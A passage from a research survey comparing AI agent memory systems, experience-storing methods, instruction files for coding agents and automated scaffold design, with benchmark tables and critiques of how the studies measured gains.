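Zhou and colleagues had more encouraging results for graph-based memory. Their comparison of twelve systems includes LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed. The comparison counts an answer as correct if it contains the expected text. The overall score in the table combines six measures of answer quality on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, each scaled so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 100. The time per question includes a share of the time spent writing to memory.

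| System | Changed facts correct (%) | Overall score | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zep | 44.4 | above 84 | 155.1 |
| Cognee (graph) | 37.8 | above 84 | 116.5 |
| MemoryOS (tiers of storage) | 35.6 | 82.0 | 28.6 |
| MemTree (tree of summaries) | 31.1 | 63.5 | 15.9 |
| A-MEM | 26.7 | 57.7 | 17.9 |
| Mem0 | 15.6 | 21.4 | 35.9 |
| LightMem (dated log) | 15.6 | 48.3 | 3.7 |

Vector search over the original text and a context window with the full history each got 20.0 per cent of the changed facts right. Zep, which stores dated relations, got more than twice as many right, but it took over five times as long as MemoryOS for a similar overall score. The faster systems change only a small part of the store with each write. MemTree, for example, updates a single branch.

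The same team also changed one part of a system at a time. When LightMem stored the user's exact words, 24.2 per cent of its LoCoMo answers matched the expected answer exactly, compared with 8.5 per cent when it stored summaries. A summary may record that a customer moved but omit the house number. Adding a planning step before the search raised SimpleMem's score on LongMemEval from 17.0 to 21.7 per cent.

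Two of the co-authors work for MemTensor, which develops MemOS, one of the systems tested. MemOS had the best exact-match score on LoCoMo but came only fifth on changed facts, with 28.9 per cent.

### Remembering a preference and acting on it

In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested both whether systems recall users' preferences and whether they act on them. They gave 50 invented users 20 preferences each and wrote three versions of the chat that reveals each preference. In one version, the user states it directly, for example by saying that pollen gives her hay fever every spring. In another, it comes up while she asks for something else, such as help with an email. In the third, the system has to infer it from her behaviour.

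After the chats, the model answers a direct question in one session, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" In a separate session, it responds to a request that the preference should affect, such as help planning a spring picnic. GPT-5 judges this second answer, which passes only if it takes the preference into account better than an answer from the same model without memory.

The best of the 16 systems, Claude 4.6 Sonnet reading the full history, acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it remembered. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3 per cent when it read the full history and 54.6 per cent when it used Mem0. The systems did worst on health preferences, where a mistake could do the most harm.

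Mem0 did well in this study but poorly in the other two. The next table compares the three studies. Its last column averages recall over the three versions of the chats.

| System | LongMemEval accuracy in *Agent Memory* (%) | Changed facts in Zhou and colleagues (%) | Preferences recalled in Feng and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 47.0 | not tested | 39.1 |
| A-MEM | 42.7 | 26.7 | 41.6 |
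| Mem0 | 32.0 | 15.6 | 60.3 |
| Letta | 27.7 | 17.8 | 42.0 |
| Zep | not tested | 44.4 | 19.2 |

Differences between the tasks explain part of the disagreement. Mem0's standard instructions tell the model to extract personal details, which suits a test of preferences but not one of arbitrary details from a long history. Short facts may also be easier for a weak model to use than long passages, even though they leave out detail.

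Zep's result is harder to explain. The system recalled only 52.9 per cent of the preferences users stated directly, while plain keyword search recalled 86.7 per cent. The gap seems at least as likely to come from a problem with the set-up as from a weakness in Zep's design.

### The dispute over published scores

Memory companies have been arguing about how their products are set up in tests since 2025. In April of that year, Mem0's developers published LoCoMo scores of 68.4 per cent for the graph version of their product and 66.0 per cent for Zep. Zep objected that Mem0 had used its product incorrectly, by registering both speakers as the user and by adding dates to the text of messages instead of using the field meant for dates. Zep's own test gave a score of 84 per cent.

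Mem0 replied that Zep had counted correct answers to the unanswerable questions but left those questions out of the total. Mem0 put Zep's corrected score at 58.4 per cent. Zep then published a revised figure of 75.1 per cent, still higher than Mem0's own score.

In August 2025, Letta reported a score of 74.0 per cent on LoCoMo with an agent that ran on GPT-4o mini and used tools to search and open files containing the conversations. Letta argued that an agent's skill with its tools matters more than a specialised memory mechanism, and that models are good with files because their training data contain so much code. It also said that Mem0 had not explained how it obtained its published scores for MemGPT. One of Letta's search tools used embeddings, so the test did not rely on plain files alone, and Letta sells a memory product too.

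Academic comparisons have similar problems. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents*) and Li and colleagues both tested memory systems on LoCoMo, using GPT-4o-mini to answer the questions and to judge the answers. Song and colleagues reported 64.6 per cent for Mem0 and 56.6 for A-MEM, while Li and colleagues ranked A-MEM higher, with 60.8 per cent to Mem0's 58.6. Each team's own system came first in its paper, and Song and colleagues took some of the rival systems' scores from earlier papers. A lead of a few points on LoCoMo is therefore weak evidence that one design is better than another.

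### Memory against the full history

Zep also pointed out that in Mem0's own tests, putting the whole LoCoMo conversation into the context window scored 72.9 per cent, more than either version of Mem0. Mem0's developers had already defended their product as more efficient, reporting that it used over 90 per cent fewer tokens than the full conversation and answered much faster.

Li and colleagues ran the same comparison on both benchmarks with two models. All scores are percentages.

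| Method | LoCoMo, GPT-4o-mini | LoCoMo, GPT-4.1-mini | LongMemEval-S, GPT-4o-mini | LongMemEval-S, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 76.4 | 84.8 | 45.6 | 66.2 |
| Vector search | 49.7 | 54.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 |
| Mem0 | 58.6 | 62.9 | 64.4 | 71.2 |
| A-MEM | 60.8 | 68.8 | 63.2 | 71.6 |
| TiMem | 75.3 | 83.8 | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| LycheeMemory (their own) | 78.9 | 89.2 | 78.8 | 92.2 |

On LoCoMo, only the paper's own system did better than giving the model the full history. The conversations are so short that using a memory system mostly risks losing information. LongMemEval-S is a better test of memory because its histories are about seven times as long. On that test, the memory systems usually did better than the full history.

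The savings in tokens depend on how many questions people ask. Mem0 used about 1.52 million tokens to build the memory of one LoCoMo conversation, roughly 95 times the conversation's length. A-MEM used 1.46 million and then about 5,600 for each question, compared with 16,000 to read the whole conversation. At those rates, A-MEM would start saving tokens after about 140 questions per conversation. On the longer LongMemEval-S histories, it would take about 13.

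LycheeMemory processes several messages together when the topic changes, instead of running a model after every exchange. It would start to use fewer tokens than sending the full history after about 17 questions on LoCoMo and three on LongMemEval-S. These calculations leave out the discount that providers give for repeated text, which would make sending the full history cheaper.

### Convergence and room for improvement

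The designs increasingly share methods. Mem0 now has a graph version, and Zep combines its graph with keyword and vector search. LycheeMemory keeps the original messages alongside extracted facts, indexes the facts by person, topic and date, and uses a model to plan each search. The experiments provide some support for keeping the original text, recording dates and searching in several ways. There is less agreement about how much of the text a model should rewrite, and the conflicting rankings of the designs don't resolve the question.

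Design choices affect results even when the model stays the same. When Li and colleagues made LycheeMemory process every exchange separately, its LoCoMo score fell from 89.2 to 81.9 per cent and the number of tokens it used for writing to memory roughly quadrupled. Reducing cost may be easier than improving accuracy, since the most expensive systems in these tests were rarely the most accurate.

Dedicated memory systems may help less as models improve. Li and colleagues tested eight of them on LongMemEval-S. With GPT-4o-mini, all eight scored 18 to 33 points higher than giving the model the full history. With GPT-4.1-mini, LycheeMemory still led by 26 points, but none of the others led by more than ten, and MemOS fell slightly behind. This fits the absorption argument, although part of the change is probably due to context window size, since a history of 115,000 tokens nearly fills GPT-4o-mini's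 window but leaves plenty of space in GPT-4.1-mini's.

A better answering model does not make up for a poor memory set-up. Zhou and colleagues tested six set-ups with four models, including GPT-5.4, and the set-ups ranked in nearly the same order with each model.

LycheeMemory scored 92.2 per cent on LongMemEval-S, but how much room for improvement that leaves depends on the grading. On questions about changed facts it scored 97.4 per cent, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best system in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues used different models and a judge that accepts an answer containing the new fact even if it also mentions the old one. Such an answer may be good enough in a conversation, but not for a task such as sending a parcel, where the system has to choose one address.

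There is more room for improvement in getting models to act on what they remember. Feng and colleagues examined 722 cases in which GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 recalled a preference but did not act on it. Giving the model the original passage fixed 30.7 per cent of them, so in those cases the search had failed to supply it. Another 53.0 per cent were fixed only when the model was given a plain statement such as "This user has a pollen allergy". The other 16.2 per cent still failed. Even this old, small model could usually act on the right fact when it was stated clearly, but a real memory system would first have to recognise that the fact was relevant, for example that a pollen allergy matters for a picnic.

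## Experiments on stored experience and automated scaffold design

For long-term memory to have a growth effect, an agent with fixed weights would have to get better at its work with every job it finished. A shopping assistant that stores a customer's new address does not meet this condition, because the address does not make it better at shopping. Since 2023, researchers have built agents that write down lessons from their own attempts and read them before later tasks. They have also begun to let models redesign the scaffold.

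### What an agent writes down after a task

Reflexion (2023), by Shinn and colleagues, had an agent write a short comment on why it had failed at a task and then try again with the comment in its context window. In Voyager (2023), an agent that plays the game Minecraft, the scaffold instead saved successes, storing each working program the model wrote, such as one to craft a tool, in a library. On later tasks, the scaffold retrieved the most relevant programs, and the model could combine them into longer ones.

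Newer systems try to store lessons that apply to many tasks. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, give the example of an agent that has to find the date of a customer's first purchase on a shopping site. Without memory, the agent looked only at the table of recent orders and gave the wrong date. Their system learns from an attempt like this in four steps:

1. The model that ran the agent judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the right answer.
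2. After a success, the model writes down which strategy worked. After a failure, it writes down what went wrong and how to avoid it. It may write up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice.
3. The software adds the lessons to the store and never merges or deletes any.
4. When a new task arrives, an embedding search finds the most similar earlier task and puts its lessons into the context window.

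With lessons from earlier tasks, the agent opened the full order history and found the right date.

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) keeps one document instead of a searchable store. The model reads the whole document before each question and rewrites it afterwards, keeping what looks useful and removing what looks wrong. A second version also retrieves the three most similar earlier questions, with the model's own answers, and updates the document before answering.

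*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, usually called ACE, that uses the same model in three roles. One attempts the task, one draws lessons from the attempt, and one turns the lessons into short entries for a "playbook". Each entry has an identifier and a count of how often it helped or misled the agent. Ordinary software adds the entries and removes near-duplicates, so the model never rewrites the whole playbook.

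### A cheat sheet for puzzles and exams

Suzgun and colleagues gave models test questions one after another without telling them whether their answers were right. The table below includes two of their four baselines. One gave the model brief instructions, and the other gave it the full Dynamic Cheatsheet instructions, including advice to write and run Python code, but kept the cheat sheet empty. The difference between the second baseline and the full system shows what the stored experience contributed.

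AIME is a mathematics competition for school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Model | Brief instructions | Full instructions, empty sheet | Cheat sheet | Cheat sheet with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2020–24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 40.6 |
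| GPQA Diamond | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.6 | 60.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| Game of 24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Game of 24 | GPT-4o | 10.0 | 19.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| MMLU-Pro Engineering | GPT-4o | 53.2 | 51.6 | 44.0 | 51.2 |

Claude's score on the AIME questions rose by 33.9 points, but the instructions alone account for 23.4 of them. Another baseline, which pasted similar earlier questions and answers into the context window without a cheat sheet, scored 39.1 per cent. Condensing experience into lessons therefore added very little on this test. It added about five points on GPQA Diamond, where the same baseline scored 63.6 per cent.

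The learning curves have two different shapes. In the Game of 24, GPT-4o first did the arithmetic without code. It then wrote and saved a Python program that tries every combination, and solved nearly every puzzle from then on. This is a small example of a level effect, because the program solves the whole game and leaves nothing more to learn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without code and hardly improved.

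Claude's cumulative accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose gradually as it collected notes. This measure is the share of all questions so far that the model has answered correctly, so it can keep rising after learning has stopped. Suppose a model gets its first ten questions wrong and then answers nine out of every ten correctly. Its cumulative accuracy is 45 per cent after 20 questions and 81 per cent after 100, although its ability has not changed since the eleventh question.

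Small models gained little, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse on one set of AIME questions with a cheat sheet than without. Suzgun and colleagues say this is because such models produce too few correct solutions to fill the sheet with good advice. They give a similar explanation for the small and inconsistent gains of DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1, and add that these models' solutions were too long. Lack of ability seems an unlikely reason for two models trained to reason. These models may have needed written tips less, as one would expect if the absorption argument is right.

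### Lessons for agents that use apps and websites

Puzzles from a single family are an easy case for memory because one trick can solve them all. Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to do everyday tasks in apps such as email, music and payments. They used DeepSeek-V3.1, and the scores average several measures of success on normal and harder tasks.

| Method | Average score (%) |
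|---|---|
| No stored experience | 42.4 |
| GEPA, which searches for a better prompt | 46.4 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 51.9 |
| ACE, learning only during the test | 56.1 |
| ACE, learning from training tasks and then during the test | 59.5 |

In the last two rows, ACE did not receive the right answers and learned from signals such as whether its code ran. The playbook more than doubled the input tokens per task. Most of this text is the same every time, so in a separate test with GPT-5.1, 91.8 per cent of the input qualified for OpenAI's discount on repeated text.

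Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank on 684 WebArena tasks, which require an agent to use shopping, administration, code-hosting and forum sites. The memory store started empty, and the tasks arrived one at a time. They compared ReasoningBank with Synapse, which stores whole earlier attempts, and Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts routines from successful ones.

| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) |
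|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| Synapse | 42.1 | 47.7 | 42.6 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 44.1 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| ReasoningBank | 48.8 | 53.9 | 46.3 |

All three memory systems searched and added records in the same way, so the differences in their results come from what they store. On the shopping tasks, adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 46.5 to 49.7 per cent. The agent also finished in fewer steps, which offset about two fifths of the tokens it used to judge attempts and write lessons, but total token use per task still rose by 4.3 per cent.

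Ouyang and colleagues say that ReasoningBank lets agents evolve continuously, and they plot a cumulative success rate above that of an agent without memory. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent with ReasoningBank led by 8.3 points overall. Its lead might have appeared early and stayed constant, or it might have started at zero and risen steadily to about 17 points by the last task. Only a rising lead would suggest that more experience would bring further gains. Comparing the lead over the first hundred tasks with the lead over the last hundred would help show which happened.

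Another of their experiments suggests a limit to how many lessons are useful at once. On the shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time with no memory, 49.7 per cent with lessons from one earlier task, and only 44.4 per cent with lessons from four. The agent therefore works best when it reads at most three lessons per task, however many the store contains. A bigger store can help only by containing a closer match to the current task, and each addition will probably help less than the last, as it did for larger datastores.

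Agents can also gather more experience from each task. When the agent attempted every shopping task five times and compared the attempts before writing its lessons, the success rate of a single attempt rose from 49.7 to 53.0 per cent. Ouyang and colleagues call this a new scaling dimension and describe a feedback loop in which better memory leads to better attempts, which in turn improve the memory. A gain of 3.3 percentage points for several times the computation is modest support for such a strong claim.

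### How stored experience goes wrong

A model that repeatedly rewrites its stored notes can lose most of their content. Zhang and colleagues ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld and found that after 60 steps the cheat sheet held 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step the model condensed the sheet to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent that the agent scored without a cheat sheet. They call this context collapse. Suzgun and colleagues had seen a milder form, in which the model wrote that earlier content was preserved instead of copying it out.

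ACE avoids context collapse by adding separate entries to its playbook, and this accounts for most of its benefit. On AppWorld's normal tasks, the standard version raised the average score from 53.3 to 70.3 per cent, while a version that rewrote the whole playbook each time raised it to 56.9 per cent.

Stored errors are a problem mainly when the agent can't tell whether it succeeded. Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on two financial tasks without giving it the answers. As it learned during the test, its accuracy rose from 67.5 to 78.5 per cent on calculations but fell from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent on labelling terms in financial reports. The model can check a calculation more easily than a label, because a wrong label looks much like a right one. Under the same conditions, Dynamic Cheatsheet got worse at both tasks.

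Occasional bad lessons seem to do little damage. Zhang and colleagues deliberately added harmful advice to ACE's playbook while it learned the labelling task from training examples with answers. ACE scored 78.3 per cent without the harmful advice and 76.1 per cent when it was added at every fifth step. It scored below the plain model only when harmful advice was added at every step. ReasoningBank's judge was right about 73 per cent of the time on the shopping tasks, and simulated judges with accuracies between 70 and 90 per cent led to similar results. Du's warning that one bad write can pollute a store may apply more to facts such as addresses, which an agent has no reason to question, than to advice that it can try and abandon.

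Some lessons fail to transfer to new kinds of work. Mind2Web, another test of web agents, includes 912 tasks from unfamiliar domains. Gemini 2.5 Flash without memory completed 31.9 per cent of the individual steps correctly. Agent Workflow Memory lowered this to 30.1 per cent, presumably because a routine from one kind of site can mislead an agent on another. ReasoningBank's more general advice raised it to 36.6 per cent. But even with ReasoningBank, the model completed only 1.6 per cent of whole tasks without a mistake, compared with 1.0 per cent without memory.

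Transfer between models is also uncertain. Suzgun and colleagues tried giving smaller models the notes that larger models had written, with mixed results.

### Do instruction files help coding agents?

Many programmers give their coding agents a file of instructions about the project, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The file may describe the layout of the code, the commands for running tests and the preferred style. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes such files as a persistent long-term memory because they save developers from repeating the same rules in every session.

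Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether instruction files help agents complete their tasks. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 138 new ones from 12 less well-known projects whose developers had written such files. Claude Code, Codex with two models, and Qwen Code each attempted the tasks without an instruction file and with one that the agent had generated using its maker's recommended command. On the new tasks, the agents were also tested with the developers' files.

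| Instruction file | Tasks | Change in success rate (points) | Probability of a difference this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by the agent | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 | 87% |
| Generated by the agent | New tasks | −2.0 | 37% |
| Written by developers | New tasks | +2.4 | 21% |

None of these changes is statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The generated files raised costs by 20 per cent on SWE-bench Lite and 23 per cent on the new tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the agents followed the instructions and so tested and explored more, but that general overviews of a project did not help. An agent can discover the layout by looking at the project's files. The researchers recommend leaving out generated files for now and writing down only what an agent couldn't learn from the project's ordinary documentation,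 such as an unusual convention.

A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed the tests, so the experiment would miss other benefits, such as code that follows the project's style. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also tests these files and compares loading the full file with pointing the agent to searchable pages. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends measuring the effect of instruction files and lists both studies as null or conflicting evidence.

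Unlike ReasoningBank, an instruction file that an agent generates before starting work contains no lessons from failures. It mostly records information the agent could look up again, so the results are stronger evidence against storing overviews than against storing lessons. A file to which developers add a line each time the agent makes a mistake would be more like ReasoningBank.

### Writing experience into the weights

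Notes have to fit in the context window, and the scaffold has to find the right ones. Training the model on its experience would avoid both problems, but ordinary training on new material tends to overwrite what the model learned earlier.

Sparse memory fine-tuning, which Jessy Lin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to limit this forgetting. Their model has a layer with a very large table of adjustable entries and uses only a few of them for any piece of text. When the model learns a new fact, training changes only the entries that the model uses much more for that fact than for ordinary text. Lin and colleagues taught models new facts in several ways and then tested them on Natural Questions. The score fell by 89 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, by 71 per cent after LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and by 11 per cent after sparse memory fine-tuning. The models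 learned the new facts about equally well in each case.

This result is promising for facts, but it doesn't show that an agent could learn a job this way over several months. Du noted that written notes are also easier to inspect and delete, and Zhang and colleagues point out that they generally take fewer resources to change.

When a new model comes out, changes to the old model's weights do not automatically carry over, so the developer would have to repeat the training. The new model can use an old playbook immediately, though much of the advice may be redundant. Text is therefore the simpler way to accumulate experience over several generations of models.

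### Models that design scaffolds

ACE and ReasoningBank change the notes but not the software that manages them. A model can also improve that software by proposing changes, testing them and keeping the best version. Automated Design of Agentic Systems, or ADAS (2024), had a model write new agents in code, drawing on an archive of earlier designs. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a coding agent edits its own code, and the edited versions that still work join an archive from which later edits can start. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 per cent while the model's weights stayed the same.

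*MemEvolve* (2025) applies this idea to memory systems. It adds memories and also changes the design of the memory system in response to how agents perform. The resulting designs gave the agent more control over its memory, arranged the memory in a hierarchy and stored it at several levels of abstraction. This contrasts with the tests of recall, in which systems that kept the original text often beat those that rewrote it. Recalling a fact such as an address requires keeping exact details, but a lesson from one task usually has to leave out details of that task before it can help with a new one.

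Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, let a model redesign almost anything in the scaffold, including prompts, retrieval and memory. The model whose performance they want to improve stays fixed. The search works as follows:

1. The researchers test a few existing scaffolds and save each one's code, its scores and a full record of what happened.
2. A coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, looks through these files, works out why earlier scaffolds failed and writes new ones.
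3. Software tests the new scaffolds on a set of search tasks and saves the results in the same place.
4. After about 20 rounds, the researchers test the best scaffolds on tasks that the coding agent has never seen results for.

They first tried this on classification tasks, in which gpt-oss-120B receives labelled examples one at a time, updates its memory and then labels new cases.

| Scaffold | Criminal charges (%) | Diseases (%) | Chemical reactions (%) | Average (%) | Added context (tokens) |
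|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 7.0 | 63.2 | 12.0 | 27.4 | 0 |
| All examples pasted in | 29.0 | 78.3 | 15.0 | 40.8 | 12,300 |
| ACE | 29.0 | 77.8 | 16.0 | 40.9 | 50,800 |
| Meta-Harness | 45.0 | 86.8 | 14.0 | 48.6 | 11,400 |

Meta-Harness beat ACE by 7.7 points on average, but about 70 per cent of that lead came from the criminal charges task, and it did slightly worse than ACE on chemistry. ACE used about four times as much text as pasting in all the examples and did no better, so its advantage on AppWorld evidently doesn't extend to every task.

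The full records were essential. When the coding agent could see only code and scores, the median scaffold got 34.6 per cent right. Adding summaries raised this to 34.9 per cent, while the full records raised it to 50.0 per cent. The summaries apparently left out the details that mattered, as in context collapse.

These records make the search expensive. A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds, and in the most demanding setting one test can produce up to 10 million tokens of records. A run could generate up to 600 million tokens, though the coding agent searches the files and reads only some of them. Developers pay for the search once, so the cost is easier to justify for a product with many users than for a single project.

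The discovered scaffolds can work with models that were not used in the search. On difficult mathematics problems, one scaffold found by Lee and colleagues raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five such models. The search produces a scaffold for a particular kind of task, so transfer to other tasks is a harder test. Another discovered scaffold ranked first among agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 on TerminalBench-2, a test of command-line work.

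Any search of this kind can overfit its benchmark. If 60 equally good scaffolds each had an even chance of solving any of 100 tasks, the best would be expected to score about 61 or 62 per cent by luck alone. A researcher who reported that score would be claiming an improvement of more than ten points when there was none, and the same scaffold would score about 50 per cent on new tasks. Lee and colleagues guard against this in the classification experiment by using separate test tasks, but a scaffold may still suit one benchmark's style of question better than the work people need done.

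Other researchers have begun to reuse the method. *HERO* (2026) describes running Meta-Harness for 4 to 11 rounds on four programming and database benchmarks, with GPT-5 as the designer. The set-up keeps the original scaffold if none of the new ones scores higher, a sensible precaution when the search uses only 50 or 100 examples.

*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model both to solve tasks and to edit its own scaffold, without a larger model to propose the changes. The model performs about as well as Meta-Harness on the classification tasks, so a small model can apparently learn some of the design work that Lee and colleagues gave to Opus 4.6.

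### Whether the gains compound

In these experiments, most of the gain from experience comes early. One pass through the AppWorld training tasks raised ACE's average score by 14.4 points, and allowing up to four more passes added only 2.6. On the financial labelling task, raising the playbook's maximum length from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens made no difference. New tasks would probably teach an agent more than repeated ones, but these results look like a one-time gain rather than a faster rate of improvement.

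The gains from stored experience do not clearly shrink as models improve. On AppWorld's normal tasks, learning from training examples with answers added 17.0 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 6.0 for GPT-5.1, but learning during the test added 8.3 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 11.6 for GPT-5.1. The two models started from almost the same score, so neither had much more room to improve. If each new model can gain about as much from experience as the last, stored experience will keep systems ahead of the same models without it by a roughly constant margin.

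Automated design is more likely to compound because one improvement can help find the next. In Meta-Harness this happens only indirectly. The scaffold that classifies diseases does not improve the coding agent that designed it, so each search produces a one-time gain. Lee and colleagues think the method became practical only with the better coding agents of early 2026, and they expect it to improve as those agents do. Scaffold design would then get faster as models improve, but its pace would still depend on progress in the models.

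The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to compounding because the agent that writes the changes also benefits from them. It outperformed a version without self-improvement, which suggests that some gains contributed to later ones. However, its weights stayed fixed, and its score on one benchmark, which rose from 20 to 50 per cent, could still level off. A growth effect would require the improvements to stay as large from one round to the next, on tasks that the search had not used.

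The experiments are also short compared with the working life that the continual-learning argument is about. WebArena's 684 tasks take an agent about ten steps each, and a person could finish many of them in minutes. An agent that stops improving after a few hundred such tasks might still have much to learn from a year of bookkeeping, where the work is more varied and a mistake may go unnoticed for months. Delayed feedback would also make the lessons harder to write, since ACE did best when it got immediate feedback on whether its code had worked.

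## Same model, different scaffold

People who use an agent usually choose a whole scaffold rather than a single search tool or memory system. Three experiments in 2026 tested the same models on the same tasks in different scaffolds. The scaffold made no clear difference in one experiment, but it changed a model's score by up to 28 percentage points in another and up to 80 in the third.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

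GAIA is a set of 466 questions for general-purpose assistants. Answering them takes web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next. Starace, an independent researcher, registered his predictions and methods before he collected any data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. He compared three scaffolds:

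- ReAct is the basic agent loop, with the model thinking before each action.
- Planner-Actor-Rater gives the same model three roles. The planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater either accepts the answer or sends the work back with a reason.
- Planner-then-executor has the model write a complete plan before it touches any tool. The same model then receives the plan in a new prompt and follows it.

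The study planned 6,255 runs, with three attempts per question, and 5,907 finished. Of the 348 that did not, 314 failed because Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages began to return an error code that Anthropic's programming library did not recognise. This fault affected only the Claude models, and only in the two planning scaffolds.

Starace's primary analysis counts every unfinished run as a wrong answer. A second analysis leaves out the runs with this fault. The table shows the results for the harder questions (Level 2), with the second analysis's results in brackets where they differ.

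| Model | ReAct (%) | Planner-Actor-Rater (%) | Planner-then-executor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 (50.7) | 22.5 (24.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 (74.4) | 59.7 (71.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 (83.7) | 65.5 (82.4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Opus therefore scored 14 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater than with ReAct in the primary analysis, and 28 points higher in the other. The 14-point figure assumes that all 43 runs lost to the fault would have failed, and the 28-point figure assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. The fault tended to occur after the software had cut earlier web addresses from a long conversation. Long conversations probably come from hard questions, so the true gain is probably between the two figures.

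The scaffolds also had different tools, which is a more serious problem. Starace used a ready-made version of ReAct in which the model had to operate a web browser itself. The planning scaffolds had a text editor and a web search tool, which used the model developer's own search service where one was available. Any comparison with ReAct therefore reflects differences in the tools as well as the loop. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with nine for Planner-Actor-Rater and six for planner-then-executor, but much of the difference may come from having to click through pages.

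Only the two planning scaffolds had identical tools. Between them, the difference for Opus shrinks to 4.3 points, or 1.3 without the faulty runs. Haiku did 20 points better with Planner-Actor-Rater, and Gemini did 11 points better with planner-then-executor. The differences for Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance.

Starace had predicted that the scaffold would matter less for stronger models. With the faulty runs excluded, this held for the Claude models on the easy questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. The prediction failed on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Starace offers two possible explanations and says he cannot tell from his data which is right. A poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability than a weak one's when the task is hard, or strong models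 may score so high on easy questions that there is little room for a gap.

The unequal tools are another possible explanation. Between the two scaffolds with the same tools, the gaps on the harder questions are 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus, much as Starace predicted. Gemini's 11-point gap doesn't fit this pattern, so the question is still open, but the experiment is only weak evidence that scaffolds matter more as models improve.

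He had also planned to turn on the models' reasoning mode, but it made costs hard to predict in trial runs, so he left it off for every model. The comparison is still fair, but the planning scaffolds might add less to a reasoning model, which might produce much of the plan by itself.

No scaffold was best for every model. Gemini with planner-then-executor had the highest accuracy on the harder questions and the lowest cost, at about 23 cents per correct answer. On the easy questions, Haiku scored 45.9 per cent with ReAct but only 22.6 per cent with planner-then-executor. Starace expected planning ahead to help most on questions with attached documents. It didn't, but only 16 questions had attachments.

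### Claude Code and Codex against simpler scaffolds

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures each model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR mostly uses ReAct and its own scaffold, Triframe. Sceptics have suspected that these make models look weaker than they are, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into their own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026 METR published a direct test of this.

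Triframe calls several copies of the model before every action. One gives strategic advice, several propose an action each, and several more compare and rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the one with the highest rating. Codex is much closer to ReAct. It runs a simple loop but has a better tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the model can start helper agents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both products give the model far longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each company has also tuned its product to its own models.

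METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. ReAct and Triframe are METR's own scaffolds, and METR compared each product with whichever of the two had done better with the same model in preliminary measurements.

To check whether a difference could be due to the particular tasks in the test, METR used bootstrap samples. In the simplest form of this method, a computer picks tasks at random from the test, putting each one back after picking it, until it has as many as the original test. From five tasks A to E, it might pick A, A, C, D and D. It then calculates each scaffold's time horizon on this sample and repeats this thousands of times. If one scaffold has the longer time horizon in nearly every sample, its lead does not depend on a few tasks that happened to favor it.

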